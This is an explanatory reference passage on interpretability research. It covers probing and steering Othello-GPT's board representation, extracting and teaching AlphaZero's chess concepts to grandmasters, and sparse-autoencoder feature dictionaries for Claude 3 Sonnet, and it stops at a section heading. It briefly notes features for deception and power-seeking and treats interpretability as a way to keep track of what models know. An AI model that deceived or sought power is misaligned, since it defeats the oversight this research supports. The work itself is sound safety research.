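# Interpreting the concepts AI systems learn, so that people can track what the systems know

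## What a learned concept is and how researchers test for one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Engineers choose the network's architecture and a score for it to improve, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the score is good. A hand-written chess program contains code to detect when the king is in check. A trained one may contain something that does the same job, but nobody wrote it, and nobody knows in advance where to find it or whether it matches the human idea.

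Here, a concept is a distinction that a person or a model draws between cases, such as "this square is occupied". Researchers want to know which concepts a trained model builds, whether its internal workings could become easier for people to understand, and what it would take to keep track of its knowledge. The methods are hard to learn on large language models because no one can list the concepts that a model of the whole internet should have. For a board game, researchers can make such a list and check their results against it. One of the most closely studied networks in the field is a small one called Othello-GPT.

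### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place each disc on an empty square where it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so anyone who has only the list of moves must replay the flips to know the position.

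Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a network that learns to continue sequences merely memorises surface statistics or builds a model of the process behind them. They trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares given as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the data indicated that C4 lies next to B4, or that there was a board at all. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers also trained a copy without any games that opened at C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

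So where, if anywhere, is the board? Othello-GPT is a transformer, the same kind of network as today's language models, with eight layers. As it processes a game it computes, for every move in the list, a row of 512 numbers. Such numbers are *activations*: they change with each input, while the weights stay fixed. The row of 512 is the *residual stream*, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to:

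stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

The attention heads copy information from earlier moves to the current one. The neurons (the "MLP" part of the layer) then transform that information.

A row of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is another row of 512 numbers, and to measure how far the point lies along it, researchers multiply the two rows entry by entry and add up the results. Many researchers suspect that networks store concepts as directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. This would be convenient because the stream is a sum, so a reading along any direction splits into the contributions of individual heads and neurons.

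### Probing for black and white

To look for the board, Li and colleagues used *probes*. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a chosen concept from the activations while the network itself stays frozen. For one square, a linear probe is

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the row of 512 activations and W is a table with three rows of 512 weights, one each for "black", "white" and "empty". Multiplying gives three scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. A linear probe can do nothing cleverer than measure along directions, so it succeeds only if the network has already done the work of laying the information out that way.

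The linear probes failed, getting between 20.4% and 23.1% of squares wrong across the eight layers. Probes on an untrained network with random weights got about 27% to 29% wrong, so training seemed to have added very little. Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, which puts a layer of its own neurons between the activations and the answer. Its error fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer, while on the untrained network it stayed near 26%. They concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

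A probe only establishes a correlation, because the information might sit in the activations without affecting anything. Researchers test for an effect with an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes in the way the concept predicts. The team picked a square, say a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe reported a black disc there instead. They did this in five successive layers, since a later layer could otherwise restore the old position from unedited information. Then they compared the network's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. When the team edited in boards that no legal game could reach, errors fell from 2.59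 to 0.06. This second result is hard to explain by memorisation, because no training game had contained such a position.

### Mine and yours

About a year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network and changed only the labels, replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" (the colour of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's colour). A linear probe for the new labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white.

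A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so a probe that recovers color from ownership must compute an exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is. A single weighted sum cannot compute an exclusive-or, but a probe with a layer of neurons can, and the nonlinear probe had been doing this conversion itself. Ownership also suits the task better than color, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labeled this way. Some attention heads attend only to every other move, which separates the moves by player.

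Once they had the right directions, Nanda and colleagues could easily edit the model's representation of the board. When they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream, the predicted moves changed as if the disc there had been flipped. Errors fell from 2.72 per position to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. Adding a direction in this way is called *steering*. Removing a direction or silencing a neuron to see what stops working is called *ablation*.

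The network had a very simple representation of the board, but for that year the published evidence suggested it had none, because the researchers had tested for it in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Probably the most important practical lesson of the example is that a failed probe shows only that one formulation of a concept is missing, and the network may still represent the concept under another.

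A middling score can mislead in the other direction. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, worked out how well one can guess the Othello board without looking inside the model and without simulating a single flip, just from which player last placed a disc on each square and when. The answer is 80% of squares. The old linear probe for black and white scores 74% in the same set-up, so it gives no evidence that the network computes flips. Garg suggests reporting the share of the available gap that a probe closes:

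(probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the accuracy possible from simple inputs alone, and the ceiling is the accuracy possible from the full input. In Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The linear probe that labels pieces as "mine" or "yours" closes 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

Even with the better labels, ordinary probes find a separate direction for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, without showing how these 192 directions are related. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe with one vector per square, one vector per state, and a rule for binding the two. It matched the ordinary probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% of their parameters. The researchers could rebuild the 192 directions from its parts, and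 edits made through it changed the predicted moves almost without error. The network seems to represent "D4 is mine" more as a combination of "D4" and "mine" than as a single unit.

### One board or many small rules

These results don't show how the network works out the state of the board, or whether it always uses the board to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, most squares are full and most empty ones are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Edits to the network's internal board still worked in these late positions, which suggests that the network uses several mechanisms at once.

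In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for the cruder calculations and found many. One rule in the early layers in effect shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are not blank. The rule is often right, but it fails when B4 or C4 already belonged to the player who moved, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. For three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal in Othello, the team found neurons in the middle layers that detect the pattern almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network is a collection of such local rules with no succinct algorithm behind it.

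In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a short decision tree to every neuron. In the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5, counting from zero), trees with at most four questions explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Ablating the neurons for one pattern hurt predictions of a square several times more when they depended on that pattern than when they depended on a different one.

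Calling the network a "bag of heuristics" is less damning than it sounds. Readers in the discussion under Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that a tidy program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks, and that its tidy structure would be invisible if all the checks ran at once. Othello-GPT also has only eight layers, while replaying a game takes up to 60 steps in sequence, so it cannot simply update a finished board after each move. Making guesses that later layers correct may be close to the best it can do.

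A stricter objection is that predicting legal next moves is weak evidence for a coherent world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions while containing no information about the board. They therefore test whether a model treats different move lists that lead to the same position alike, and whether it separates lists that lead to different positions. Othello-GPT's results depend on its training data. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), summarising the results in *From States to Dynamics*, report that a version trained on human championship games fails to treat the same board as the same state, and that it produces mostly invalid games when researchers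 replace a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games does not have this problem. The championship set was also far smaller, at roughly 140,000 games before the researchers set some aside for testing.

Cao and colleagues found that even the better version gives some probability to illegal moves, and that the total rises over the game to 7.1% near the end. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate above, which counts only the single most likely move.

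Other studies have found the representation of the board to be robust. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, interpret the evidence as showing that language models trained on Othello internalise its rules and do more than memorise patterns. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games at once, for instance ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost trapped discs turn over. Directions learned from one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. Where the rules conflicted, a small circuit in the middle layers determined which set the network applied. On openings legal in both games, steering that circuit could raise the share of probability on moves valid only in ordinary Othello from 48% to 68%, or lower it to 1%.

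What a network represents and how it computes that representation are separate questions, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Othello-GPT represents the board, and edits to that representation control its moves. It seems to compute the board through many local rules, some of which are sometimes wrong. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) classifies cases like this as world models that explain only part of a system's behaviour, which seems about right.

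### More concepts than dimensions

Othello is too easy a test case in one respect, because the board needs only 192 directions and the residual stream has 512 dimensions, which leaves room for all of them. A language model must represent vastly more concepts than it has dimensions. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, it does this with overlapping directions. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) attribute to superposition the fact that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

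A small example shows how overlap can work and when it fails. A *feature* is a direction proposed as the model's representation of one concept. In this example, five features share only two dimensions, with their directions 72 degrees apart around a circle. A feature counts as "on" when the measurement along its direction is above 0.5.

| Features actually on | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
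|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one feature on, the reading is correct despite some interference. With features 1 and 3 both on, the readings wrongly indicate that only feature 2 is on. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are rarely on at the same time, which is plausible for language, since few sentences involve both tax law and jellyfish. The picture also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. If the horizontal axis is a neuron, it has a positive value for features 1, 2 and 5, so its activity alone isn't enough to identify which of them is present. One response is the sparse autoencoder, a second network meant to separate the overlapping features. Researchers disagree about how much superposition prevents people from reading single neurons.

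### Present, used, understood

Reports about what a model "knows" often treat three separate claims as one: that some information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, and that people can say what it means. Othello-GPT is a clear example of how each claim can be separated from the others.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Even in the untrained network, a linear probe got about 73% of squares right, because random weights still pass along some trace of the moves, but nothing in that network used the trace. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude more generally that a signal which appears whenever a thing is mentioned, and only then, may still not represent it. On the accounts they favour, the signal must also play a causal role in the model's successful behaviour.

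A model can use information even when people describe that information badly. Li and colleagues correctly showed by intervention that the model's moves depend on its internal representation of the board, although researchers then still described that representation in terms of black and white.

Researchers can also have a good description of what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network uses it. Lin and colleagues found "clock neurons", whose activity follows the move number more than the moves themselves. Information about how late it is in the game could plausibly help the network, since corner squares are never legal in the opening, but it was still unclear to them how the network uses these neurons.

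Tracking what a model knows requires all three claims to hold, but that isn't enough, because models change and any list of findings is incomplete. The five tests below are this reference's own working standard, and the field has not agreed on one.

1. Researchers can locate the piece of knowledge in the model's activations. In Othello-GPT they can, down to a direction for each state of each square.
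2. They can describe it well enough to predict new cases. The mine-and-yours labels pass, with up to 99.6% accuracy on games that the probe had not seen.
3. They can show that it drives behaviour. The edits to the board do this about as convincingly as any experiment in the field.
4. They can follow it as the model changes, during training or from one version to the next. The experiments above examined finished networks, so this is mostly open. One result from Chawla and colleagues is a warning. They trained a network on ordinary Othello together with a copy of the game whose square labels they had shuffled. The board directions for the two had almost nothing in common at first sight (a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is identical), yet a single rotation brought them to 0.98. Anyone who tracked the raw directions alone would have lost a concept that was still there.
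5. They can estimate how much remains unread. The decision trees of Singh and colleagues leave more than half of the neurons in one layer without a good short description, and their ablations weakened the targeted predictions without abolishing them, which they take as a sign of mechanisms still to be found. This is a network of 25 million parameters whose entire subject is a board game.

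## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

The facts of a chess position are as easy to list as those of an Othello board, but playing well depends on judgements that players have argued about for centuries, such as whether a king is safe. A program that plays better than any person may also rely on judgements that no human player has made.

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. Its designers gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. Human vocabulary had no influence on its concepts, so any human idea found inside it is presumably there because it helps AlphaZero win.

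The program has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A search procedure then explores possible continuations, runs the network on the positions it reaches, and concentrates on the lines that look best. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates towards the actual results of the games.

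### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human chess concepts at every layer of the network and at many points during a million training steps. Each concept was a function that turns a position into a number. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The team wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and scored them on other positions, with 0 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one.

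For many concepts, probe scores were low on the raw input, on the untrained network, and for roughly the first 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly with further training. Across the network's twenty layers, scores rose through about the first ten and then leveled off.

To get closer to what the network uses, the team also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result from human concepts. The simplest version uses only the pieces on the board:

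predicted result = tanh(w₁·pawns + w₂·knights + w₃·bishops + w₄·rooks + w₅·queens + constant)

Each count is the player's pieces minus the opponent's, and the tanh function maps the total to between −1 and 1. Dividing every weight by w₁ gives the value of each piece in pawns. By 128,000 training steps, these values were close to those beginners learn. When the team used broader concepts instead, material and space began to matter at 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility had little influence until about 32,000.

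This evidence is still correlational, but Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the measurements and found that it learned concepts in much the same order. The version from training step 32,000 beat the version from step 16,000 in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. Later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king.

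AlphaZero developed its opening knowledge between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, but what it learned sometimes differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, two of four runs put around 90% of the probability on one standard reply, and the other two favoured a different reply almost as strongly. A list of what one trained AlphaZero has learned would therefore be partly wrong for another.

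The probes also left a lot unexplained. If scores level off halfway through the network, the second half must be choosing moves or computing things the probes didn't test for. Some human concepts also become harder to detect as training continues. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score is harder to read from the later layers, and its formula for threats fits AlphaZero less well as AlphaZero gets stronger.

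McGrath and colleagues examined the 12 extreme cases in which a probe for Stockfish's overall score rated White too highly. In every one, Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore captures in progress because separate code in Stockfish looks ahead through them, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently has to do some of the looking ahead itself. So at least some of the probe's worst errors occur where the network's evaluation contains more than the human formula does. The team also split the activations into components without using human labels, and could not explain most of the components in the later layers.

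### Finding a concept without naming it

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people didn't know. Because people can't label examples of a concept they don't know, the team derived the labels from AlphaZero's own choices.

*How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, describes how the team chose which chess positions to study. AlphaZero played 1,308 games from varied openings. The team then kept 3,974 positions in which two late versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo chess rating scale, disagreed about the best move. What the stronger version had learned since the earlier one ought to matter in those positions.

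In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and other lines that it considered and rejected. The method assumes that some concept explains the preference and that the network represents this concept as a direction. At every move, the preferred line should then score at least as high along that direction as the rejected one:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

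Here v is the concept vector, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small forces most entries to zero, so the concept involves only a few of the 16,384 numbers in the layer. For a plan meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution.

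As printed, the problem has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. The working code presumably requires a margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and a layer has only three numbers. The preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 0, 1) after the first move and (1, 0, −0.5) after the second. Only the first number is higher for the preferred line after both moves, and the smallest vector that meets the margin is (1, 0, 0).

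Many directions can fit a single comparison, so the team added rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They also tested the method on concepts people already have. On new positions, the constraints held 99% of the time for vectors representing types of piece, 92% for themes from a collection of strategy puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's formulas. Strengthening the vector for a strategic theme inside the network could make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme. The same kind of intervention settled the Othello case, but here it was used on themes that already had names, so the evidence that the new vectors drive AlphaZero's play is less direct.

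### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the vectors this search finds are useless for teaching, because some fit only the position they came from and others represent things every strong player already knows.

To see what a vector represents, the team ran AlphaZero's search on other positions from its games and kept those in which the vector again separated, at every move, the preferred line from a rejected one. The concept has no description, so these positions, which the team calls prototypes, stand in for it from here on.

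The first filter keeps only concepts that another network can learn. The student network is an early version of AlphaZero, the latest one that picks the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. The team trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on prototypes learned faster, and in the examples that Schut and colleagues plot, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. It also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may have helped partly because they are good training material in general. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

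The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters (players with the highest title in chess). The team ran 17,184 positions from each through the network. In the last layer before the two outputs split, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. The team then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number k of directions from either set:

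novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

They kept a vector only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

"Novel" overstates what the second filter measures. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to play it, so it would hardly appear in a sample of games. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which biases the comparison toward AlphaZero's directions. Players' reactions are probably better evidence of novelty.

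### Four grandmasters

The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the four players who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Their scores are anonymous.

In the first phase, each player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the players saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases, and did not tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

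| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards.

One of the first-phase puzzles illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. On move nine, White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead plays it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop takes two moves to reach the square the grandmaster chose immediately, and the only difference in the resulting position is that Black's pawn is on h6.

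This difference matters several moves later. In one critical line, White's queen captures on d4, and Black's knight jumps to g4, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White recaptures. By the usual count, White has given up 9 points for 6. White still stands better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is lost if the pawn has not moved.

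After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move "clever as it provokes h6". Provoking a pawn move is a familiar idea. If anything is new here, it is combining that idea with a slow queen sacrifice. Even that is partly interpretation, because in AlphaZero's main line Black avoids the sacrifice and the queen stays on the board.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's plan is to gain space by pushing a pawn forward from in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They tried to relate the new concepts to human ones by linking vectors that are active in the same positions, and this concept was linked to "space" and "recapture". But the full network contains 29% of all possible links, so a single link isn't very informative. The grandmaster still improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept. By the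 second test of tracking, a description good enough to predict new cases, people seem to have learned something from the examples that neither they nor the researchers can put into words.

Other concepts did not transfer. One seems to involve valuing space and active pieces above material. In the first phase, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position illustrating this concept. In the third phase, the same player considered the right pawn advance but rejected it because Black's rook could then hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero treats the rook as badly placed there, and in its line White keeps advancing.

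### How much the scores can support

Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The published standard error of 0.12 cannot be right, because these rises and falls imply one of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven. A cruder check ignores the size of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would move in the same direction about 11% of the time. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is limited, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

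The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Between the tests, every player studied a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, many of them quiet and strange-looking, and may simply have learned to expect such moves. Schut acknowledges in the thesis that the team did not test the players on concepts they had not been taught, but argues that these players work with chess engines all the time and that a general improvement would still be a good outcome. A general improvement would be good for the players, but it would not show that the vectors isolate teachable units of knowledge, which is the claim that matters for reading a model's concepts. Testing each player on a few puzzles from another player's set would have helped a lot.

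Scoring players by whether they chose AlphaZero's move also makes the result harder to interpret. A different move of equal strength counts as a failure. In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, so they may have learned more than their scores indicate.

The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, so their success is very weak evidence of what fraction of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The 97.6% that failed is not a measure of alien knowledge either, because that group includes one-off patterns and familiar ideas, and nobody has sorted it. The method also searches only for sparse directions, and for only one concept per plan. Concepts that are real, important and hard to teach are the most worrying for someone who wants to track what a system knows, and this design discards them without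 counting them.

### Judging a machine by its pupils

The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard in 1988 that fits this kind of work. A weak learning system improves its own performance. A strong one can also state what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An *ultra-strong* one improves the performance of the people it teaches. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, measure this as a difference between two groups:

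effect = average score with the machine's explanations − average score from self-study

The grandmaster study has the first term and lacks the second.

In a trial by Ai and colleagues, participants had to find the fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, which means choosing the test that most evenly divides the components that might still be faulty. With eight such components, a test that divides them four and four yields 1 bit of information, and one that divides them one and seven yields about 0.54. A learning program had worked out this strategy and expressed it as short logic programs. Language models turned the programs into plain-English explanations, which were graded by a panel of three language models, two of which had also written explanations. Human experts then picked correct explanations from among the top-rated ones.

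The analysis covered 144 people recruited online: 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also read the explanations from the language models, and 42 read short explanations by human experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits, or on two related problems that tested whether the strategy carried over. In a later, exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, those who read the expert explanations did clearly better on circuits than those who had only practice and feedback, but those who read the language models' explanations did not.

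The language models that wrote the explanations date from early 2025, and current ones may do better. I expect the other finding, that the ratings failed to predict what people learned, to last longer. The language models had rated the longer, more structured explanations above the hand-made templates from earlier studies in which people did learn. The trial doesn't directly test the chess result, because the grandmasters are far more expert than these participants and learned from solved positions instead of prose. But it does show why a comparison group is worth including, since the machine's knowledge was already in readable form and the explanations were correct, yet they added nothing measurable to what people learned.

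### Knowledge that arrives as a proof

Researchers had to extract concepts from AlphaZero's activations and then argue about whether they were real, whereas a computer can check every step of the AI proofs of 2026 without anyone looking inside the model that produced them. In November, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, the original would take more than five years to read and the short version about 211 hours. A reader who finished the short version would still have to work out which ideas make the proof succeed.

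## The feature dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet

The chess study searched for one concept per plan, and a probe can find only a concept that someone has already chosen and labelled. Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might represent, so researchers wanted a way to find all its concepts at once. Their main tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The best-known such dictionary is probably the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024.

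### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

The method takes superposition for granted. If an activation is a sum of overlapping directions, the autoencoder has to work out which directions went into it. Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength for each feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a row of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned constant, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches a feature off. The second layer, the decoder, holds a learned direction dᵢ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds everything up, plus a constant c, to rebuild the activation:

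x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large sample of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths, each multiplied by λ and by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its direction, and so favours sums with few terms. Without ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Neither term measures meaning, but researchers hope that the short description of an activation with the lowest loss will also be the one in terms of the model's own concepts.

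In the earlier example, five features share two dimensions, with their directions 72 degrees apart. Suppose the decoder has learned exactly these directions, each of length 1, and each encoder row is the same direction multiplied by 1.45, with a constant of −0.45. When only feature 1 is on, its reading is 1.00 and none of the other four is above 0.31. The encoder turns the first reading into a strength of 1 and the others into 0, which removes the interference and makes the reconstruction perfect. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1.

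When features 1 and 3 are both on, only feature 2's reading of 0.62 is high enough to give a nonzero output, so the encoder activates feature 2 alone, at a strength of 0.45. This is wrong, but its loss is only about 0.07. The correct output, features 1 and 3 at full strength, would have no reconstruction error but a loss of 0.20, so training favours the wrong output. Such coincidences are rarer in a real model, which has thousands of dimensions, but an autoencoder can still reconstruct an activation well from the wrong features.

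### The Golden Gate Bridge and other features

Anthropic's researchers had first tried the method on a model with a single layer, and it was unclear whether it would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three were trained on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where the team expected to find abstract concepts. On an average token (a word or piece of a word), fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that were.

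Twelve million features are too many for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, read passages that activate a feature, wrote an explanation of the feature, and used it to predict how active the feature would be on other passages. This is a small automated version of the second test of tracking. Templeton and colleagues ran it on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features scored significantly better. Neurons were an easy baseline to beat at the time, though Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand most neurons directly.

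Opus also graded labels on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the passage) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text on which the feature fired). The team did this in detail for four features that they had picked for being easy to interpret, with about 1,000 activations each. One was the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Passages that activated it strongly were almost all about the bridge, while those that activated it weakly included some about other bridges and monuments. In each of several languages, it was also the most active feature, on average, across the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

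To test whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature affects behaviour, the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest natural value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is the study's most famous result, but the experiments on computer code are more informative. One feature activated on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and invalid inputs. When the researchers raised its value on correct code, Claude predicted an error message the code would never produce. When they lowered it on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

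Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. The researchers forced it on while Claude worked out the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

These interventions push features to several times their natural maximum, so they are better evidence of what a feature can do than of what it ordinarily does. Ablations come closer to normal operation. The team gave Claude the unfinished text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and switched off each active feature in turn to see how much less likely "sad" became relative to "happy". The two features with the largest effects were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Two of the three most active features were far more superficial, with one firing on "be" in "want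 to be" and the other on the word "alone". How strongly a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters for the model's answer.

Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned against reading much into their existence. For example, a model needs some way to represent lying in order to follow a crime novel.

### Missing boroughs

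Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, and dozens of streets in many of them. To check whether the feature dictionaries also covered the boroughs, the researchers gave the model each borough's name and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet labeled these features, and a person judged whether any label referred specifically to that borough. In the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

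What a dictionary misses depends mostly on how rare it is. The team checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below

1 ÷ number of features that ever come on

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working features, roughly 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. This is a problem for tracking what a model knows, because much of the knowledge people most want to find, such as how to make a particular pathogen, is presumably rare in the training text.

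The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no entry in the dictionary. For example, the features "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" could together represent New York City. But a reader would then have to know which combination of features to look for, and couldn't just look the concept up.

### Splitting and absorption

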